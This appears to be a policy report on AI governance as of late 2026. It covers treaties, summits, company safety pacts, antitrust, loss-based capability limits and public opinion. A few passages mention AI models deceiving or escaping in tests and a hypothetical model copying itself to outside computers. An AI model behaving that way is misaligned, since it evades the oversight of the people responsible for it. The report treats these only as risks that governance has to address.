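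Critics see WAICO as an instrument of Chinese influence. Magliveras describes it as a project that one state has devised and so far carried out, and cites the suggestion that China will use it to shape discussions at the UN. Members with few AI experts may rely on Chinese drafts, and aligning standards could make it easier for Chinese companies to sell to them. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves. Even if its members have equal votes, WAICO could still depend on a member that supplies most of its staff, money and technology.

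Both readings are plausible, and the agreement alone is not enough to decide between them. Better evidence would be who runs and funds the secretariat, and whether members can get help testing a Chinese model that has caused harm. Participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues say China has so far done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments.

### Summits, Pax Silica and the Manchester Compact

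The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 falls between the G7 and the UN. The host chooses the guests and the theme, and the meetings issue voluntary declarations. At Bletchley, 30 countries commissioned a scientific report on AI safety. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes itself as inspired by the IPCC. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN Panel, so a fairly small forum tried out an idea that the UN later adopted for all its members.

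The AI summit series moved to Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration on inclusive AI. India hosted the first summit in the Global South in February 2026. Guterres argued there that AI's future could not be left to a few wealthy countries or billionaires, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). More countries have been heard as the series has moved, but the host still decides how much of each summit's agenda covers catastrophic risk.

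At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, President Donald Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US government prefers groups it leads, such as Pax Silica, a nonbinding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June. Tanner and colleagues found that many wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

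Smaller states can sometimes join both rival groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. A country in both groups can seek American chips and Chinese models and tell each side what the other has offered. It may lose this freedom if either side demands exclusive loyalty or the two groups adopt incompatible technical standards.

Britain hopes to bring the rivals together through the Group of Twenty (G20), which it will chair in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain has not published a text or said how countries would join.

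The G20 has 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union as members. Unlike the G7 or WAICO, it includes both leading AI powers, and it is small enough to negotiate a detailed text. Its weakness is representation, since the African Union has one seat for 55 countries. The host can also affect who attends. In November 2025, Trump announced that the United States would not invite South Africa, a G20 member, to the 2026 summit.

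The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block a compact that looked like global regulation. Britain could make every commitment voluntary, which might win an American signature on a document that changes little. Or it could open a stronger text to willing states outside the G20, which would produce firmer commitments, perhaps without the United States.

### What states without frontier developers can do alone

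Smaller states have written arms treaties without the great powers. In 1996, negotiations that required consensus produced only modest limits on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside that process, with strong support from campaigners. The negotiators could decide by a two-thirds vote, so they did not have to accept the exceptions the United States wanted. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

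The treaty still had large effects. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost ended. Even the United States used hardly any after 1991, although it agreed in 2024 to send some to Ukraine. Many members had owned or used mines, so their own restraint made a difference.

That restraint weakened when a powerful state outside the treaty became more threatening. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the danger from Russia.

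In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the negotiations, voted against it. The treaty gives its members a legal basis for condemning nuclear weapons and commits them to help victims of nuclear testing. Some investors have also cited it when refusing to finance weapons producers.

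A ban on building frontier AI would resemble the nuclear treaty. If every country except the United States and China joined, the ban would cover only about 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. The Netherlands could do more than most countries by restricting the machines needed to make advanced chips, but this would put it in direct conflict with much stronger states.

Limits on using AI would be closer to the landmine treaty, because most governments decide what their own armies, police and hospitals use. They could refuse to let AI choose human targets, or buy only from developers that allow independent tests and report serious incidents. Developers would be more likely to accept such conditions if countries set them together. Suppose meeting them would cost a developer $50 million. A country whose business is worth $5 million to the company could not persuade it to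 comply, but 20 such countries, worth $100 million together, probably could.

The countries would have to apply the same conditions to American and Chinese products, or buyers would switch to the supplier with fewer conditions to meet. Open models would remain a problem, because developers who give their models away would not lose sales by refusing the conditions.

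## Agreement among companies, scientists and opposed political camps

Countries can set the same conditions for AI suppliers without sharing the same reasons. One may fear cyberattacks, while another may fear losing its film industry. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. One of his examples was protecting endangered species. Some supporters believe people have duties to nature, while others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

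Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, almost everyone favors free speech, but people argue over whether it covers a particular insult. Agreements on AI often start this way because more parties are willing to sign a general principle than a specific rule.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. Researchers seemed to be split between "near-term" problems, such as biased algorithms, and the "long-term" effects of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups keep their different outlooks but work together on selected policies that served both. In a summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they added that the real disagreements do not neatly match that division. Unlike scholars choosing shared projects, legislators must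 also settle who enforces a law and who pays for it.

Opposed politicians can agree in this way too. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked most state AI laws for up to ten years. Some Republicans wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians, or objected to federal interference in general, while Democrats defended consumer and civil rights laws. They could stop the proposal without agreeing on what the states should do. Whether a federal AI law should override state laws was still a "hotly debated issue" in November 2026, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

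### Incident reporting, until someone writes the rules

Four camps that disagree about AI could all support a law requiring developers to report serious incidents. The table lists each camp's typical reasons for supporting it.

| Main worry | Why reports would help | Incidents that matter most | Who should see the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Near misses show that control is failing | Deception or escape in tests, even without harm | Safety researchers and other developers |
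| Present harms | Victims need evidence | Wrongful arrests, biased decisions, harm to children | The public and the courts |
| National security | Officials learn attackers' methods | Hacking, help with weapons, stolen models | Officials with security clearance |
| Jobs | Workers get early notice | Layoffs and unsafe automated management | Employees and unions |

The agreement weakens when someone has to define "serious". Suppose that in one year a developer learns of 4 escapes in tests, 20 hacking cases, 300 complaints of discrimination and 50 customers that replaced staff. A law that covered everything would produce 374 reports, only 6% of which would concern escapes or hacking. Security officials would want a narrower law, but the other camps would then have little reason to support it.

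Whether to keep incident reports secret is harder to settle. Publishing a report may teach hackers a new method, while sealing it stops a victim from using it in court. California's definition of an incident centers on catastrophic harm, and the state exempted the reports from its public-records law. These choices mostly suit people worried about extinction and national security. The European Union's definition of a serious incident includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Neither definition covers layoffs. In November 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill to make employers report job losses caused by AI.

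Splitting the subject into several laws avoids some of these fights. But each law has fewer supporters, and companies that oppose it can concentrate on one camp at a time.

### Three statements with unlikely allies

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

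No country has enacted the ban. The text leaves out who would enforce it, so a signer who wants a world treaty and one who distrusts international bodies could both support it. The text also leaves out who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, so signers could later disagree about whether the ban should end.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published a month earlier during the UN General Assembly, contained a more definite request. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. The organizers gave examples, such as controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission, but left the choice to governments. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

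*The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026 had signers with the widest range of opinion. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the signers as a "rare coalition".

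This description is fair. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier development. Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, helped found effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development. Other signers include Rumman Chowdhury, who works on present harms; the head of the Authors Guild; and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which depends on open models. Elmore and Verdon can both object to self-serving regulation, but pause campaigners will probably find Anthropic's proposed rules too weak, and accelerationists will probably find them too strong.

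More than 1,000 people signed the statement. Anthropic still sold shares to the public the next day and raised over $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The company had filed for the sale weeks earlier, so the sale is weak evidence of whether the statement will affect its reputation over time. But the signers didn't ask anyone to take a specific step that outsiders could later check. A coalition this broad can make a company's safety claims less credible, but its members would probably disagree over any law meant to make the company safer.

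### What competing companies can do together

Shared standards are the easiest form of cooperation because each company can apply them alone. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below a level each company chose for itself. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

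Companies can also exchange information, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's public models and published the results. Companies are much less willing to share how they build their models. When the testing organization METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate safety reason, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead.

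In a conditional pause, each company promises to stop if the others do, so none has to go first. Suppose four companies consider a three-month pause. If all four stop, each gains 0.5 units from the lower risk, after subtracting lost sales. A company that stops while a rival secretly continues loses 3 units. It should join only if it is at least 86% sure that all three rivals will comply. If each rival is 90% likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all three will is 73%, so the company should not join.

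If evaluators inside each company could expose cheating early enough to cut the loss from 3 to 0.5, a company would need to be only 50% sure that the others had stopped. The condition removes the fear of stopping first, but only checks can reduce the fear that another company has not stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing development without halting it. The first step is checks by outside evaluators, to whom Anthropic has promised access whatever its rivals do. The second is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably.

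Some existing conditional promises could instead let one careless company weaken a careful one's standards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them. A company can also stop development without any promise from its rivals. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, despite a real competitive disadvantage.

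### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the companies' justifications. They judge most other joint conduct by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A shared safety test would probably pass, but a promise not to release stronger models before an agreed date looks much more like a limit on output.

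Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law when they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would encourage cheap, unsafe work. The Court replied that an association cannot defend a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies make a similar argument when they blame the race between them for the danger.

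Within about ten days of Amodei's essay, an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development, which might harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse and proposed structured safety talks instead.

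Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. But many wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply in a business review letter that it does not intend to sue. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller likewise thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

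A letter of this kind does not stop customers from suing. It is probably enough for shared tests and incident reports, which restrict little, but it is weak protection for a joint slowdown. Companies could instead ask lawmakers to impose the same limit on all of them, since obeying a law is not a private agreement. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this kind of regulation, as does Amodei (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI improving itself. Legislation takes longer than a deal among four companies, but officials who answer to voters would make the decision. An American law would still not bind a Chinese developer working in China.

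### The same principle, two opinions of the measure

On November 30, 2026, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and countries have security reasons to build strong AI, but people must keep control. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one.

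Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested the measure. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the later models were about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.1.

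In a December 4 reply for Anthropic, Kaplan welcomed shared measures, published the company's loss curve and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. The dispute was over whether loss could serve as the limit.

Each company tests its models on its own private code, so the companies' scores aren't directly comparable. If the same model scored 0.76 on OpenAI's code and 0.80 on Anthropic's, where lower scores mean stronger models, a common limit of 0.76 would stop OpenAI at that model but let Anthropic build a stronger one. An outside body could fix this by keeping a single secret test for everyone.

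A limit on loss would still not account for reinforcement learning, so it could block GPT-4.5 but allow the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that such a limit would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Each company has a motive to prefer a measure that restricts its rival more, but Kaplan's objection is still convincing because the gap appears in OpenAI's own models. His objection is to using loss alone, and Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, so the two companies may agree more than the exchange suggests.

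They disagree more about who would check. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan supports evaluators inside the companies. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed OpenAI's plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, but a company accepts little real limit if it chooses the test, marks it and decides which safeguards are sufficient.

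The dispute could also weaken companies' restraint. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes. Companies that cannot agree on where the danger begins may also fail to cooperate.

### What company safety policies leave out

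Mengesha's March 2026 paper finds that the leading companies' policies are strongest on prevention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of dangerous capability that trigger stricter safeguards, and named who decides. But the policies mostly cover how each company handles its own models. They contain no joint plan for an emergency involving several companies, or for an unclear one, such as a model that has copied itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself.

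Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. In the case of the escaped model, a developer might promise to share ways of recognizing it, and a cloud company might promise to shut down the accounts running it. The authority could see in advance whether each was relying on the other to act first.

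Good plans could earn a company government contracts or access to public computing. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Filing plans with an authority instead of with one another might reduce the competition-law problem. Mengesha admits that companies could file impressive plans they don't intend to carry out, or press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Regular exercises would expose some empty promises, because a company would have to show that it had the staff and tools its plan described.

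### Company knowledge and industry capture

Regulators depend on what companies know about their models, and industry experts have improved safety rules before. Engineers from companies that used CFCs served on the Montreal Protocol's technical panels and helped find substitutes that governments could hardly have found alone. Many of those companies would have to use the substitutes themselves, so they had a reason to find ones that worked.

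Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve it instead of the public. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing did not fully explain a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

Strict rules can also benefit an industry's leaders. A $20 million annual audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. California reduces this problem by applying its main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A limit on the pace of development could still protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf raises this concern about Amodei, whose company was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

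Regulatory capture explains Amodei's other positions less well. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that states should mostly be free to go beyond a federal law, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but rejects Amodei's "race to the top". Under that strategy, Anthropic stays near the front so that rivals will copy its safety practices, but they may also copy its speed.

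Companies should therefore supply evidence and test whether a rule is workable, while people who do not depend on them set the limits. Those people would have to expect companies to rename their work to escape a limit. Westover and Sheffield list resistance to such renaming among their requirements for a definition of capabilities research. The people setting limits would also need evidence that others can examine. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for what it showed.

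## How domestic publics limit or push governments

A government that agrees with a rival to limit AI also has to get those limits accepted at home. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Putnam (1988) compared this to playing two games at once. A leader faces foreign counterparts at one table and legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other, and a move that works at one table can be ruinous at the other.

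Putnam calls the domestic stage of a negotiation "ratification". It can be a formal vote or any other approval a deal needs in practice, such as the cooperation of unions that could strike against it. People at home can only accept or reject the deal, because changing it would reopen the talks abroad.

### Two negotiations at once

Suppose a scale measures how strictly a treaty limits frontier AI, from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban). Country A can ratify anything from 20 to 60. Its legislators consider a weaker treaty pointless and a stricter one too burdensome. Country B can ratify anything from 50 to 90. The last column assumes that the negotiators settle halfway between the weakest and strictest treaties both countries can ratify.

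| Situation | A's win-set | B's win-set | Possible deals | Likely deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20–60 | 50–90 | 50–60 | 55 |
| Industry campaign in A | 20–45 | 50–90 | None | None |
| Public movement in A | 20–70 | 50–90 | 50–70 | 60 |
| B's legislature demands at least 58 | 20–60 | 58–90 | 58–60 | 59 |
| B's legislature demands at least 65 | 20–60 | 65–90 | None | None |

If an industry campaign lowers A's ceiling to 45, a treaty becomes impossible, even if both leaders want one. A public movement that raises the ceiling to 70 gives them more room to negotiate.

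The fourth row shows how a tight domestic limit can strengthen a negotiator. B's officials can truthfully say that their legislature will reject anything below 58, so they get a stricter treaty than before. American officials used this tactic in the 1970s Panama Canal negotiations, reminding the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result. But if B's legislature demands too much, there is no deal. Every negotiator also has a reason to exaggerate such limits, so the other side will look for evidence of them in polls, votes and elections.

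A leader may also promise something in good faith and then fail to get it ratified. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and it can discourage cooperation as much as deliberate cheating. The Senate's two-thirds rule gives American negotiators more bargaining power but makes other governments warier of dealing with them.

What people will accept in a treaty depends on what they expect to happen without one. Someone who thinks an AI race is harmless sees nothing to lose by rejecting a treaty, while someone who expects a disaster may accept a flawed one. A serious accident could therefore widen a government's win-set, the range of deals it could get approved at home, without any change in the treaty.

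Disagreement among voters can sometimes help a government reach a treaty with a rival. Suppose 45% of voters want a treaty that limits data centers and would rather have no treaty than one that limits dangerous capabilities. Another 45% have the opposite preference, and 10% would accept either. Each treaty would then beat no treaty by 55% to 45%, so the negotiators could agree to whichever one the rival preferred. If 90% favored the first treaty and rejected the second, the negotiators could win approval only for the first.

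Foreign pressure can also help one side of a domestic argument. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. Putnam found that a faction in each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding but could not get it adopted on its own. Officials in Washington and Beijing who want stricter AI testing could use each other's demands in the same way.

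### When any deal looks like weakness

Public hostility to a rival makes an agreement harder to ratify, whatever its terms. In a 1986 experiment, the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

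An AI treaty could lose support in the same way. If 60% of voters liked its terms but a quarter of those supporters turned against it because China had proposed it, support would fall to 45%.

A rival's behavior elsewhere can have the same effect. President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Although the invasion did not change the number of missiles the treaty allowed, Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

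Leaders with a reputation for toughness may find it easier to make peace, as Richard Nixon did with China in 1972. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) partly supports this, finding that presidents known as doves are less credible when they propose arms reductions. But a dovish president can make up for this by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators, usually in return for concessions.

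### Fallout protests and the 1963 test ban

On March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. From 1958, scientists in St. Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. In November 1961, a new group, Women Strike for Peace, organized demonstrations in about 60 American cities.

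In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Historians have good evidence that the protests influenced officials. Records from the Eisenhower administration show that world opinion was one reason it suspended testing in 1958. Kennedy had Norman Cousins, a leader of the anti-testing group SANE, carry messages to Khrushchev and later help organize support for ratifying the test ban treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling much of the credit for moving the president toward the treaty.

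It is harder to show that protest brought about the 1963 agreement. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, when the public was still worried about fallout. By 1963 the two superpowers had been through the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow had fallen out with Beijing, and Washington feared a Chinese bomb. Any of these could explain the timing.

Public pressure helps explain what the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered. The treaty banned the tests that put fallout in children's teeth but allowed underground ones, which most people never noticed. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

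Opponents at home also shaped the treaty. In May 1963, 34 senators sponsored a resolution supporting a ban that left out underground tests, which gave Kennedy an idea of what could pass. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, endorsed the treaty on condition that the government keep testing vigorously underground and stay ready to resume other tests. Kennedy agreed. A president may have to make such concessions to win support from skeptics, and these removed much of the treaty's effect on the arms race.

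### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American defense researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That November, voters in eight of the nine states with freeze measures on the ballot approved them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following May, but the Senate rejected it.

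Most Americans told pollsters they favored a nuclear freeze. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported one too, but Reagan opposed it and won 49 states. Many voters evidently wanted a freeze but cared more about other things.

The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner, who studied the records of governments and peace groups, gives them a great deal of credit. Others give more weight to Gorbachev's arrival in 1985, Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons or the American military buildup.

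In November 1981, weeks after a huge demonstration in Bonn, Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. The offer was partly a response to European protesters, and many officials expected Moscow to refuse. It did, and the American missiles arrived in 1983 despite the protests. But in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, accepted much the same terms. The protesters had helped bring about a proposal that later leaders could use.

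### What polls find about limits on AI

Polls in several countries find support for limits on AI, but the questions differ too much to rank the countries. The table paraphrases the questions and gives results from the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing, Ipsos, YouGov, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, in that order.

| Place, date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China, April 2023, 566 people online | Should developers pause the largest AI models? | About a third supported a pause of six months or longer |
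| 32 countries, April–May 2024, 23,685 adults | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | 83% agreed in China and 39% in the United States |
| Britain, January 2025, 2,344 adults | Should the law forbid developing AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favor |
| United States, April–May 2025, 3,128 adults | Should government keep safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% chose rules and 9% chose speed |
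| United States, September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |

The Chinese results are the hardest to interpret. The survey on a pause was small and unrepresentative, and Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. People can also be optimistic about AI products and still support safety rules. About nine in ten people in the Beijing survey wanted an ethics and safety framework for large models. Finke considers public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that data for most countries are sparse.

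None of these questions is about a treaty with a rival. Gallup found that more Americans wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies than alone, but this doesn't show support for working with China, which is not an ally. In the same survey, about four in five people thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. They may want both safety rules and an American lead, and a pollster would have to make them choose between the two to find out which they want more.

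Answers can also conflict within a single survey. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, describe a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. When asked who should regulate AI, respondents preferred the companies developing it, but only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Many had probably thought little about the subject before the survey.

Broad support may also have little political force if few people act on it, and a smaller but more committed group can then defeat a popular policy. Suppose 70% of voters favor a limit and 30% oppose it, but only 2% of supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 5% of opponents. A legislator who backed the limit would gain the votes of 1.4% of the electorate and lose those of 1.5%.

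Few people respond when governments ask for their views on AI. Aaronson and Moreno examined consultations that drew 510 submissions in Australia, 73 in Colombia and 326 in the United States, or about one for every million people in the US. Governments did little to publicize the consultations, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to the submissions. A citizens' assembly can give people more time and information, but it would not show how many voters care strongly about AI.

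### The 2026 American elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided dozens of local measures on data centers. CNBC counted 41, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), while the pollster Lundry counted 47 in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). In both counts, the side that wanted restrictions won all but one.

Most of the results were lopsided. In Lundry's count, the restricting side won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned four decisions to rezone land for data centers, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. The restricting side averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. The one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, was a proposal for independent reviews and public hearings on large industrial projects.

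Those voters made up less than 1% of the national electorate, and people in Wilmington had gathered signatures to get the question on the ballot. But large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground also opposed having a data center built in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In an October poll cited in Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), 71% of people in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

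The issue may not have decided many votes. Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal reported that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a much larger survey, of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*).

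CBS News, however, found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concluded from exit polls that data centers had been a top issue. These findings can all be true, because a voter may call data centers a major factor when asked about them directly but still choose the economy when asked to name a single issue.

The best evidence that data centers rarely decided votes is that most Republicans told CBS News they did not want a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Climate Power, a campaign group, reported a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), but many of the voters who preferred Democrats on data centers may have been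 voting Democratic anyway. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) points instead to widespread exasperation with President Trump.

The motives behind the opposition matter for any AI agreement. Lundry called this an affordability election because people were worried about their electricity bills. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek discussion that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Someone worried about bills might accept a data center if its operator paid for a dedicated power plant, even though that would do nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

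Politicians may still act as though AI had decided the election. Semafor reported that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers (quoted in Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026). PBS News reported that winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centers (*Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). The industry's campaign money did not prevent this. Leading the Future, a political network that had announced about $100 million in backing, lost the only competitive race it entered, according to Hashim (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

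Hashim agrees that AI rarely decided votes but thinks the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely. The morning after the election, Hashim expected that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump would still have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto. A treaty would need 11 Republicans if every senator voted.

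Local restrictions could slow American AI without any treaty. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity. Such bans could weaken American negotiators, because China has less reason to make concessions for a limit that American voters will impose anyway. They could also help negotiators, since a president could more easily ratify a limit on computing power if many towns had already refused to host data centers. But the ballots were not about China, so they are weak evidence that Americans would accept a joint limit or foreign inspectors.

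### Where voters cannot remove the government

Ratification need not be democratic. In Putnam's example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a 1930 treaty that limited warships. In China today, a deal on AI would need the support of the Communist Party leadership and the cooperation of the military, ministries, companies and local governments. Chinese leaders may find it easier to deliver what they promise, but outsiders can see little of the bargaining among these groups, so foreign negotiators have little way to tell whether a claim about domestic resistance is true.

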